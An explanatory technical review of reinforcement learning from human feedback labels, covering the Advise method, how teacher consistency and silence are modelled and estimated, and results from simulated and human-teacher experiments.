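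The reply holds as long as each source is as reliable as its probabilities imply. If the agent uses C = 0.8 for a teacher whose true consistency is 0.55, it multiplies the odds by 4 per net label instead of 1.22. An overconfident learner can have the opposite effect, leaving the labels with too little influence. If the value-based policy gives the best action a probability of only 0.001, it takes five net labels at C = 0.8 to raise that to about one half. And if the best action never has the highest value in the agent's random draws, its estimated probability is 0, and no number of labels can raise the product above 0.

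### What a label is worth in reward

Advise does not have to use Bayesian Q-learning. With an ordinary Q-table and Boltzmann exploration, the value-based policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ). Since [C/(1 − C)]^Δ equals exp(Δ × ln[C/(1 − C)]), the combined policy is

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) × [C/(1 − C)]^Δ = exp( [Q(s,a) + τ × ln(C/(1 − C)) × Δ] / τ )

This is action biasing under the softmax rule, with the net label count as H(s,a) and τ × ln(C/(1 − C)) as the weight β. Cederborg and colleagues used a temperature τ of 1.5 and a consistency C of 0.7, which gives a weight of 1.5 × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.27, so each net label counts as much as about 1.27 units of reward.

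In the top-middle square of the grid, moving right is worth 9 and moving up into the wall is worth 8.1. One mistaken "right" label for moving up raises that action's score to 9.37, so the agent prefers it to moving right. The net count does not decrease over time, so this preference lasts until the teacher corrects it.

The formula improves on a weight chosen by trial because it shows how the weight should depend on the teacher. At the same temperature, a label from a teacher with C = 0.9 should count 2.6 times as much as one from a teacher with C = 0.7. The designer still has to choose a temperature that suits the size of the rewards.

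With beliefs that sharpen over time, the worth of a label changes as the agent learns. In the example with values of 9 and 8, suppose the action worth 8 receives one net "right" label at C = 0.8:

| Visits to each action | Chance of taking the action worth 8, without the label | With the label | Rise in value that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 56% | 1.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.17 |

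The label strongly influences the agent while the agent's action values are uncertain, and has very little influence once the agent has good evidence of its own. Knox and Stone had to add a separate mechanism to produce such a decline, either a fixed schedule or traces of recent training. Here the influence declines as the values become more certain, although in Erskine and colleagues' version the designer controls how quickly this happens by choosing σ.

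### A lopsided version

Cederborg and colleagues, who tested Advise with human teachers, did not use the formula for a single best action. They multiplied the Boltzmann policy by p = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), the probability for each action judged separately. An unlabelled action has p = 0.5, and no amount of praise can raise p above 1. Praise can therefore at most double an action's weight compared with an unlabelled one, while blame can push it towards zero. At C = 0.7 the two formulas multiply the weight of a labelled action, relative to an unlabelled one, as follows:

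| Net label count | Separate judgement, p / 0.5 | One best action |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1.97 | 69 |
| +1 | 1.4 | 2.33 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent's own values give a praised action a probability of 10% and an unlabelled one 90%. Five net "right" labels raise the praised action to 18% under the separate formula and 88% under the other. If instead only the 90% action is labelled, with five net "wrong" labels, its probability falls to 20% under the separate formula and 12% under the other. In the three-action example with C = 0.8, the separate formula gives 0.38, 0.50 and 0.12, so the agent still goes straight more often than left.

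The lopsided formula suits a teacher who approves of several actions, since praise for one hardly lowers the probabilities of the others. However, it combines the evidence only roughly, because the Boltzmann probabilities describe a choice of one action and add up to 1, while each p is the probability that a particular action is right, judged separately from the rest. The choice of formula also affects what kind of teaching works. Under the lopsided one, a teacher who only praises can do little to change a strong preference and has to mark bad actions as well.

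### Does Advise convert labels into values?

Griffith and colleagues present Advise as an alternative to methods that turn feedback into a reward or a value. Their version of action biasing, one such method, converts each label into plus or minus a reward r_h and adds it to the action value with a weight. The weight rises by b after each label and decays by d at other times. The designer has to tune r_h, b and d, whereas Advise needs only C.

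A reviewer disputed the contrast, arguing that counting labels to obtain Δ "essentially" converts them to values. Griffith and colleagues answered that Δ is a value only in the sense that it leads to a probability. The agent never treats Δ as an amount of reward, and Δ never interacts with the action values inside the learning algorithm. In reply to another reviewer, they agreed that Advise is in principle most similar to methods like action biasing, and said that the main theoretical advance was its probabilistic interpretation of feedback.

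The reply is correct that labels do not enter the update of the action values, but this is also true of action biasing, so it does not distinguish Advise from that method. The reviewer is right about how agents choose actions when they use Boltzmann exploration with the single-best-action formula, because a label is then worth a fixed amount of reward. The reply's claim is stronger for Bayesian Q-learning, where no such fixed amount exists. The difference that holds in both cases is that Advise derives a label's strength from the teacher's consistency, which a designer can estimate by checking a sample of labels against known answers.

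How much a label counts also matters when a teacher changes standards on purpose. A third reviewer gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels would guide exploration and that the values learned from task reward would take over once the teacher stopped giving labels.

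Whether the agent's learned values can outweigh old labels depends on how it computes its value-based policy. Suppose a teacher labels an intermediate step "right" five times early on and then stops. Those labels stay in the count, and at C = 0.8 they keep multiplying the step's weight by 1,024. A Bayesian Q-learner can eventually become certain enough to outweigh them. Under Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1.5, the same labels act as a permanent bonus of about 10.4 units of reward, so the agent will keep favouring the step unless the better action is worth at least that much more or the teacher starts marking the step as wrong.

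## What happens when feedback is rare, wrong or from unreliable teachers?

The number of labels an agent needs depends heavily on the teacher's consistency C. Under the formula that judges each action separately, 95% confidence that an action is best requires a net label count of 3 at C = 0.8 and 15 at C = 0.55. For a best action, a correct label raises the count by one and a mistaken label lowers it by one, so the count grows by 2C − 1 per label on average. The agent therefore needs about 5 labels at C = 0.8, where the count grows by 0.6 per label, and about 150 at C = 0.55, where it grows by only 0.1. When C is close to 0.5, halving its distance from 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

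Rare feedback costs much less. If the teacher comments with probability L, the agent has to take an action 1/L times as often to collect the same labels. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with four combinations of L and C, for which the same arithmetic gives:

| Setting | L | C | Times the agent must take a best action to be 95% sure of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduced frequency | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
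| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Reduced consistency | 1 | 0.55 | 150 |

### Advise against the older methods

The tests used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received +500 for winning, −500 for losing, −1 for every time step and +10 for each pellet. One person marked the best action in every state by hand. A program then produced labels from these answers, getting some wrong and omitting others at chosen rates.

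Griffith and colleagues combined Bayesian Q-learning with Advise, action biasing, control sharing or reward shaping, and tested each combination in 500 runs of 300 episodes. The scores below give the total reward relative to Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A negative score means that feedback reduced the total reward. The published table prints the L and C values for reduced frequency and reduced consistency over the wrong columns, so this report follows the column names, which agree with the text and the learning curves.

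| Setting | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | **0.77** |
| Ideal | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | **0.45** |
| Reduced frequency | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | **0.21** |
| Reduced frequency | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.16** |
| Moderate | Pac-Man | **0.25** | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Moderate | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.22** |
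| Reduced consistency | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | **−0.01** |
| Reduced consistency | Frogger | **0.05** | −0.32 | 0 | 0.02 |

Advise did best in six of the eight cases. At C = 0.55 it gained practically nothing in either game, but it did no damage because it gave each label very little weight. In Frogger, action biasing was slightly ahead at this consistency, by less than the spread between runs. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, Advise came third. According to the paper, action biasing gives labels more weight than they deserve, and in this case feedback was frequent enough for the extra push towards the goal to help.

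Control sharing had the worst result, −2.87, because of how it measures the influence of feedback. Each label raised that influence by 1, and each step without a label lowered it by 0.001. At an influence of 1, the agent takes the action with the best feedback record, so one label was enough for feedback to determine the agent's choice in that state. Since every action received a label, the agent hardly ever went back to using its action values, although 45% of the labels were wrong.

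The comparison gave Advise an advantage because it received the true C in every setting, while the other methods kept the parameters that had worked best with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues argue that knowing C would not have told a designer how to set those parameters, and they separately tested one of them, the amount of reward each label counts for. When a label counted as 1,000 units of reward, action biasing beat the baseline in Pac-Man with moderate feedback but fell far below it at C = 0.55, where ignoring the labels worked best. A designer who knew that the teacher was poor could therefore have avoided most of the harm by lowering the value of a label. The simulated teacher also made exactly the kind of errors that Advise assumes, independent of each other and equally common in every state.

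### A larger game and a wrong estimate

The designer's choice of parameters matters again when the task grows. On a 6-by-6 Frogger grid with four cars, the teacher's answers came from long runs of Bayesian Q-learning and covered 33,360 states. With moderate feedback and unchanged parameters, Advise still learned faster than the baseline over 50,000 episodes, while the other three methods made almost no difference. In those methods, feedback loses influence with every step. An agent in a large world needs many more steps to learn and to return to a state, so the feedback had lost most of its influence before it could help. A slower decay would fix this, but the designer would have to find the right rate by trial and error. Advise instead uses the teacher's consistency as its parameter, which does not depend on the size of the grid.

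In practice nobody knows a teacher's consistency, C, exactly. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise estimates of 0.55, 0.8 and 1 for a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8 and who commented half the time. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as without feedback. In both games, it learned faster with an estimate of 1 than with the correct value. They recommend the closest possible overestimate of C, but warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare.

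The risk arises because the factor for each net label, C/(1 − C), is infinite at C = 1, so the agent considers only the actions with the highest net count. Frequent feedback corrects the resulting mistakes. If the agent follows a mistaken "right" label, it keeps taking the bad action, but the teacher labels that action "wrong" four times out of five, so the agent soon tries something else. If the teacher leaves after that first label, however, every other action has a probability of zero, and multiplying by the value-based policy cannot raise it, however much task reward the agent collects. Because the agent also stops trying the best action, Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. If the agent assumed C = 0.8 instead, experience could outweigh the mistaken label.

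### Estimating each teacher's consistency

An agent can estimate C by comparing a teacher's labels with its own action values. In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues did this with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for estimating two unknown things that depend on each other. Here the agent knows neither which action is best nor how reliable the teacher is. For one action in one state, it starts from C = 0.5 and repeats two steps:

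1. It computes P, the probability that the action is best, from the labels, the current C and its own policy.
2. It updates C to the expected share of correct labels: C ← (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / number of labels.

Suppose the action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and the agent's own policy gives it a probability of 90%. The first update gives C = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The labels then raise the estimated probability that the action is best to almost 1, and C settles at 0.8. If the agent's policy gives the action only 10%, the same labels lead to C = 0.26 and then to 0.2, so the agent treats the teacher's labels as usually wrong.

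Labels for a single action cannot decide between these two readings, because a teacher who is right 80% of the time about a good action produces the same labels as one who is wrong 80% of the time about a bad action. Only the agent's experience of task reward can distinguish them, and early in training it has none. With four equally likely actions, P starts at 25%, and the calculation again ends at 0.2, so an untrained agent would judge a reliable teacher to be usually wrong. To limit this problem, the method averages C over all the situations the agent meets, giving more weight to those with many labels and large action values. Early estimates then count for little, but only if the table of action values starts near zero, as the paper acknowledges.

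Once the agent has a value of C for each teacher, it combines their labels by multiplying the odds C/(1 − C). For example, four teachers might have consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If all four label an action as right, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of 9 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.43 ≈ 23. If the fourth teacher labels it as wrong instead, the factor is 126, because that teacher is usually mistaken and so their disagreement supports the others.

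Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose consistencies (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher commented on a fifth of the actions. Over 200 runs, the estimates of C for all eight approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than both ordinary Q-learning and an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with C = 0.2 helped about as much as one with C = 0.8 when the agent estimated C, but severely impaired learning when the agent assumed C = 0.8.

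Sensors can act as teachers, as well as people. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier form of the method. A wristband had to recognise what its wearer was doing, and could save power by computing simpler measurements. The teachers were cameras and infrared sensors around the house. If a sensor and the wristband's simple measurements pointed to the same activity, the choice of simple measurements was labelled "right". The wristband learned faster than with Q-learning alone and ended with a higher reward.

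### Choosing what to ask

Erskine and colleagues extended the approach with an agent that keeps a probability distribution over each teacher's consistency, instead of a single number, and chooses which actions the teachers should label.

The distribution starts as if the teacher had already given 90 correct and 10 mistaken labels. The agent then adds the expected numbers of correct and mistaken labels from all states, recomputes which actions are probably best, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This starting assumption keeps the agent from wrongly judging a good teacher to be unreliable early in learning, but it also makes the agent slow to recognise a bad one. Suppose only 30% of a teacher's labels are correct (C = 0.3) and the agent can already tell exactly which ones are wrong. After n labels the estimate of C is (90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n), which stays above 0.5 until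 the teacher has given 200 labels, so until then the agent still counts the teacher's praise in favour of an action.

In Pac-Man, agents that estimated C in this way did well with true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while agents that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when the assumption was wrong. The best result came from an agent that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8. Estimating C is therefore useful when the teacher's consistency is unknown, but a designer who can measure it beforehand should use the measured value.

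To choose its questions, the agent goes through the actions it took in the last episode and computes the probability p that each was the best one available. It then requests labels for the most doubtful. The usual measure of doubt, Shannon entropy, is highest at p = 50%. But an agent that knows nothing about four actions gives each of them 25%, and an action at 50% is already a favourite. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale p before computing the entropy:

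p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of actions

| Probability that the action is best, N = 4 | Ordinary entropy | Rescaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The experiments covered Pac-Man, a taxi game and four maps of Frozen Lake, in which the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. Four simulated teachers had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In a further test, the agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Five simulated teachers, with consistencies from 0.9 down to 0.3, each commented about 10% of the time. The game scores are areas under the learning curve, where higher means faster learning. The patients' scores are the percentage of time their blood glucose was in the target range.

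| Task | No feedback | Labels for random actions | Labels for doubtful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Diabetes, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Diabetes, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
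| Diabetes, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask added 38% in the maze, where every successful route passes through a few narrow gates, but less than 1% in the taxi game and on the easy map. Erskine and colleagues suggest that the agent's doubt is a poor guide to what to ask when a task has many good solutions. If two actions are equally good, its estimate for each may stay near 50%, and it keeps asking a question whose answer makes no difference.

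The agent can also use its own progress to decide when to ask for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm requests help when its performance gets worse or stops improving, within a fixed budget and with a pause after each request. It learned to pick up a cube with a 100% success rate, compared with 61% without help. It used 13.2% of the budget, while an arm that always asked used 26.6%. However, an arm that asked at random moments also reached 100%, with 12.6% of the budget, because the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any moment.

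The evidence for letting the agent select its questions is therefore strongest in tasks where a few decisions determine the outcome. None of these experiments involved real people, who may find doubtful cases harder to judge than obvious ones. If C is lower for the questions the agent selects, part of the gain disappears.

### Other ways to discount advice

Occasional errors average out as labels accumulate, but not when the agent carries out advice at once. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated robot that had to wipe a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way. A second program, already trained on the task, suggested an action in a quarter of the steps. The learner used Sarsa and followed each suggestion with a fixed probability, called obedience.

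With perfect advice, even a learner that followed only 25% of it earned much more reward than one learning alone. At C = 0.8 the advice hardly helped, while at C = 0.95 the learner did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often did not make up for errors, and at C = 0.75 it slightly reduced the reward. Mistakes had such a large effect because many of them, such as reaching for a second object with a full hand, ended the attempt. If a learner receives advice in a quarter of its steps and a fifth of that advice is wrong, always obeying means following wrong advice in 5% of steps. Its chance of getting through 20 steps without doing so is 36%, compared with 78% if it obeys only 25% of the time.

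Low obedience therefore helped when advice was poor. But the learner ignores good and bad advice equally often, so the advice it follows still contains the same share of errors. Cruz and colleagues suggest that obedience should fall as the learner gains experience. Advise achieves this with Bayesian Q-learning, without a separate parameter.

A person may also know which parts of their advice are uncertain. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, represent this uncertainty with subjective logic, a calculus that separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. An opinion has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate a, the probability in the absence of evidence. The opinion is converted to a probability with the formula b + a × u. If an adviser fully recommends one of four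 moves with an uncertainty of 0.5, the opinion is b = 0.5, d = 0, u = 0.5 and a = 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.625.

The agent treats its own policy as an opinion without uncertainty and merges the two before training begins:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − b₂d₁)

For a move to which the agent gives 25%, the merged belief is 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, so the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3. Under this formula, a full recommendation always multiplies the odds by 1/u and a full warning multiplies them by u, before the agent rescales the probabilities. An uncertainty of u therefore has the same effect as one label from a teacher with C = 1/(1 + u).

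Dagenais and David tried this on a 12-by-12 Frozen Lake map with an agent that adjusts its policy directly and does not learn action values. The table gives the average number of times the agent reached the goal in 10,000 episodes. Without advice, the average was 698.

| Uncertainty u | Equivalent C | A program advising on every square | A person advising on 10% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,768 |
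| 0.2 | 0.83 | 9,686 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 7,974 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 5,094 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,503 | 1,126 |

At u = 0.6 and above, the differences between the advised and unadvised agents were not statistically significant. Both advisers knew the whole map, and the human adviser was one of the paper's authors. The experiment varied how much the agent trusted the advice but not the quality of the advice, so it measures what an agent loses by doubting a good adviser. Whether stated uncertainty protects an agent from a bad adviser remains untested.

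A language model can estimate its own uncertainty at every step. In Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser is BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards. It learned from 21,500 examples produced by a route planner. At each step it predicts the next action eight times, each time with a random 10% of its internal signals switched off. The agent averages the predictions and computes their entropy H, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then chooses actions with the probabilities

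π(a) = (1 − H) × π_LM(a) + H × π_agent(a)

where π_LM is the language model's averaged prediction and π_agent is the agent's own policy. The task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Method | Success, 4×4 grid | Success, 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 5.9% | 0% |
| Advice that fades on a schedule | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Advice without the uncertainty estimate | 94.0% | 72.3% |
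| Advice weighted by uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These differences are large, but they come from a single random seed. The fine-tuned model chose the same action as the planner 99.17% of the time, so the agent rarely had bad advice to resist. The model's stated confidence was off by 0.20 on average, worse than the 0.14 to 0.15 that Bhatta and colleagues cite for the earlier work they build on. However, its Brier score, another measure of its predictions, improved from about 0.2 to 0.06.

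One weakness of the blending rule is that the weight depends only on the language model's confidence, so the agent's own experience cannot reduce it. Suppose the model gives 96% to a wrong action and 1% to each of four others, while a well-trained agent gives 99% to the right one. H is then 0.14, on a scale where five equally likely actions have an entropy of 1, and the agent takes the right action only 15% of the time. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities, as Advise does, would raise that to 80%.

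### Shared mistakes and deliberate deception

The simulated teachers in the experiments with Advise and its extensions erred at random, at a fixed rate and independently of each other, but real errors often cluster. Cruz and colleagues trained programs as advisers, and the one that earned the most reward had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean a table. It had never visited some of the states on the other route, so its advice there was uninformed. Learners did better with an adviser that had earned less reward but had practised both routes.

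A single value of C can't reflect differences in a teacher's accuracy between states. If a teacher is right 95% of the time in half of the states and 45% in the other half, the average is 0.7, and the agent multiplies the odds by 2.33 for every net label. In the first half the correct factor is 19, so the agent gives each label too little weight. In the second half the correct factor is 0.82, because the labels are wrong more often than right, but the agent still trusts them. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating C separately for groups of states, which would help if the teacher gives enough labels in each group.

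Errors that several teachers share are harder to detect. If eight teachers with C = 0.8 all approve of an action, they multiply its odds by 4⁸ = 65,536, but if they all learned the same mistaken rule, their agreement provides no more evidence than one label. Estimating C can make this worse. In the version by Erskine and colleagues, the agent uses all teachers' labels to help infer which action is best, and judges each teacher's reliability against that inference. If three teachers share a mistake and a fourth is right, the agent lowers its estimate of the fourth teacher's C, unless its own action values already favour the right action. The 2021 version avoids this circularity by comparing each teacher only with the agent's own policy, but it still multiplies the labels as if they were independent.

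A teacher who always lies is harmless once the agent has learned that C is below 0.5. A more careful adversary could label most states honestly and lie only about critical actions. If 95% of its labels are honest, the agent estimates its consistency at about 0.95, so three lies about one action shift the odds by a factor of 19³ = 6,859 in the wrong direction. Averaging over more states raises this estimate further, because the teacher is honest in most of them. Limiting how far one teacher can shift the odds in any state would reduce the damage, but would also slow learning from honest experts. Erskine and colleagues note that any real application would need tests against adversarial teachers.

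Any fault in the task reward also affects the estimate of C, because the agent judges its teachers by what it has learned from that reward. For the garden robot, the reward favours the route across the flowerbed, but the owner scolds the robot for taking it. The more experience the robot gains, the less reliable the owner appears. If most of the owner's labels concern the flowers, the estimate can fall below 0.5, and the robot would then count scolding as a reason to cross. Yamagata and colleagues recommend that the people in charge respond to a low estimate by checking both the teacher and the reward function.

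## How do real people's judgements, and their silences, compare with simulated ones?

The simulated teachers in the tests of Advise knew one correct action for each state and made mistakes at random. People may approve of a move that a simulated teacher would reject, and they often say nothing. Cederborg and colleagues compared the two by having 26 volunteers and an oracle judge the same Pac-Man moves.

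### The same videos, judged by people and by a program

The researchers played Pac-Man on two boards, winning some games and losing others, and made a five-minute video for each board. The volunteers first played the game and judged a practice video. They then watched the two test videos and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move, so slow reactions did not matter much. On average, the volunteers pressed neither key for 30% of the moves.

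The oracle had learned one policy that always won. It labelled a move as right if this policy would have chosen it and wrong otherwise. It gave no feedback on moves it had not seen during its own training.

The researchers then used each set of labels to guide a Q-learning agent through 1,000 games. The agent used Advise with the formula that evaluates each action separately, and with an assumed C of 0.7 for every teacher. Q-learning always finds an optimal policy on these boards eventually, so they measured the average score over the 1,000 games.

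| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

On board 3, the people's labels added 59 points and the oracle's added 18, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better. The published margin of error for the people's score, ±4, is too small because it treats 30 runs with one person's labels as independent. If all the variation came from differences between people, the margin would be about ±23, and the people would still be ahead. But the researchers built only one oracle, and one built from a different winning policy might have produced better or worse labels.

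### More than one good move

The researchers attribute this to people accepting several ways of winning. The oracle labelled some good moves wrong only because its own policy would have chosen another. Its labels were more reliable in dangerous situations, where often only one move lets Pac-Man escape the ghost.

Suppose two moves are equally good, and each gets one label. The oracle labels the first move good and the second bad, so at C = 0.7 the formula gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. An agent with equal action values for both takes the first move 2.3 times as often as the second. If the agent has already learned how to win after the second move, the oracle's labels steer it away from that move. If a person labels both moves good, the formula gives them equal probabilities, so only the action values affect the choice between them.

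This result is evidence against the assumption, built into Griffith and colleagues' version of Advise, that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind. The formula still works when a teacher praises several actions, so a teacher who criticises every alternative does more harm.

The assumption can also distort estimates of C. Suppose a designer checks a teacher's labels against an answer key that lists one action per state. Half of the checked labels come from states with two equally good actions, and the agent takes each of these equally often. A teacher who correctly praises both will match the key only half the time in those states. If the teacher's other labels are all correct too, the designer will estimate C as 0.75 instead of 1.

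### Does silence mean approval?

After the first round of judgements, the researchers told 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These volunteers were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. The researchers told the other 13 that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. This group was to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups judged mirror images of the earlier videos, so the moves were equivalent but looked new.

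| Instructions | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

On board 3, the instruction to use silence as approval eliminated people's advantage over the oracle. This may be because they were told to scold any move that was not the best, which made them as strict as the oracle.

The researchers also changed how the agent interpreted silence. With the first-round labels, the agent learned faster if it counted silence as a "right" label, even for the volunteers who had learned to use silence as criticism.

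The choice of videos could explain the results even if people don't stay silent when they are satisfied. The researchers' play was much better than random play, which almost always ends in death. When they labelled every move in the videos as right, without consulting any teacher, the agent did significantly better than when they labelled every move as wrong. An agent that counts silence as approval is therefore partly imitating the researchers.

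Videos of bad play would help separate the two explanations. If treating silence as approval still worked best, the teachers probably meant it that way. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for tests on tasks with different proportions of good and bad moves.

### Silence as evidence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, let the meaning of silence depend on the teacher's habits. In their model, the teacher first judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. A teacher who thinks it was correct stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. A teacher who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise scolds. The probabilities of silence are therefore

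Pr(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

Pr(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Silence is evidence about whether the action was correct unless μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal. In that case, the model treats labels as Advise does, with C = 1 − ε.

Suppose an agent can move in four directions, exactly one is correct, and each has a prior probability of 25%. It moves left, and the teacher says nothing. This teacher misjudges 5% of moves and prefers praise to scolding, staying silent after 10% of the moves that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong. The update is:

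if left is correct: Pr(silence) = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

if left is wrong: Pr(silence) = 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

Pr(left is correct | silence) = 0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05

The other three directions rise to 32% each. The same silence from a teacher with different habits leads to a different conclusion:

| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability that left is correct after silence |
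|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Praises and scolds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

Praise would raise the probability to 86% for all three teachers.

To find out which habits people have, Loftin and colleagues asked internet users to train a virtual dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog had to run towards that side. Users could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the sessions by whether users responded to more than half of the correct moves and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

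| Habit | Volunteers, sessions | Paid online workers training the same dog, sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 125 | 25 |
| Praises and scolds | 93 | 151 |
| Mostly scolds | 6 | 1 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 1 |

The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. This probably explains much of the difference between the two columns. Few teachers in either group mostly scolded, so when a teacher gave mostly one kind of feedback, silence usually meant the move was wrong. In the Pac-Man study, agents learned best by treating silence as approval. The quality of the filmed moves may explain this contrast, but the tasks also differ, since only one direction was correct for each rat and a Pac-Man player often has several acceptable moves.

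The dog study also measured real teachers' accuracy, which is rare. Volunteers got 8.5% of their explicit labels wrong, compared with 3.4% in the first study with paid workers. These rates correspond to C of about 0.92 and 0.97, well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. But anyone could see which way the dog should run, so teachers would probably make more mistakes on a harder task.

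### Learning a teacher's habits

Loftin and colleagues turned the model into two algorithms. In SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), the designer specifies the teacher's habits in advance. I-SABL infers them during training. It alternates between estimating the habits and estimating the correct actions, much as Yamagata and colleagues do to estimate C. If labels have already settled the right answer in some states, the agent can check whether silence there tended to follow correct or wrong moves. In each state, I-SABL takes the action with the highest score:

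score(a) = α × Δ(a) + β × (number of silences after a)

Here Δ is the net label count and α is positive. β is positive if silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests criticism. In the example, one silence from the teacher who mostly praises would count as about 0.6 of a "wrong" label.

In the first user study, SABL learned the whole task correctly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that averaged feedback as +1 and −1. Its success did not come from interpreting silence, which the designers had set it to ignore. One difference is that SABL used only the last label after each move, so a user could correct a mistake immediately. The other methods added up every press, so a burst of mistaken praise took many corrections to undo.

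The second study tested whether inferring the habits helps. I-SABL fully learned the task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still ignored silence (p < 0.01). Most sessions came from people who mainly gave praise, which favours an agent that can learn from silence. Only 26 people completed training with at least one agent.

A simulation on a 15-by-15 grid shows what happens when the agent misunderstands the teacher. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took, with the number of explicit labels in brackets.

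| How the agent reads silence | Teacher mostly praises | Teacher mostly scolds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the teacher's habit | 65 (51) | 51 (11) |
| Infers the habit | 69 (54) | 76 (15) |
| Ignores silence | 153 (71) | 191 (37) |
| Assumes the opposite habit | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |

Interpreting the teacher's silence correctly more than halved the number of steps, but interpreting it the opposite way was much worse than ignoring it. Inferring the teacher's habit gave most of the benefit without requiring the designer to guess what silence meant. A teacher who mostly scolded also had less to do as the agent improved, because correct moves needed no response.

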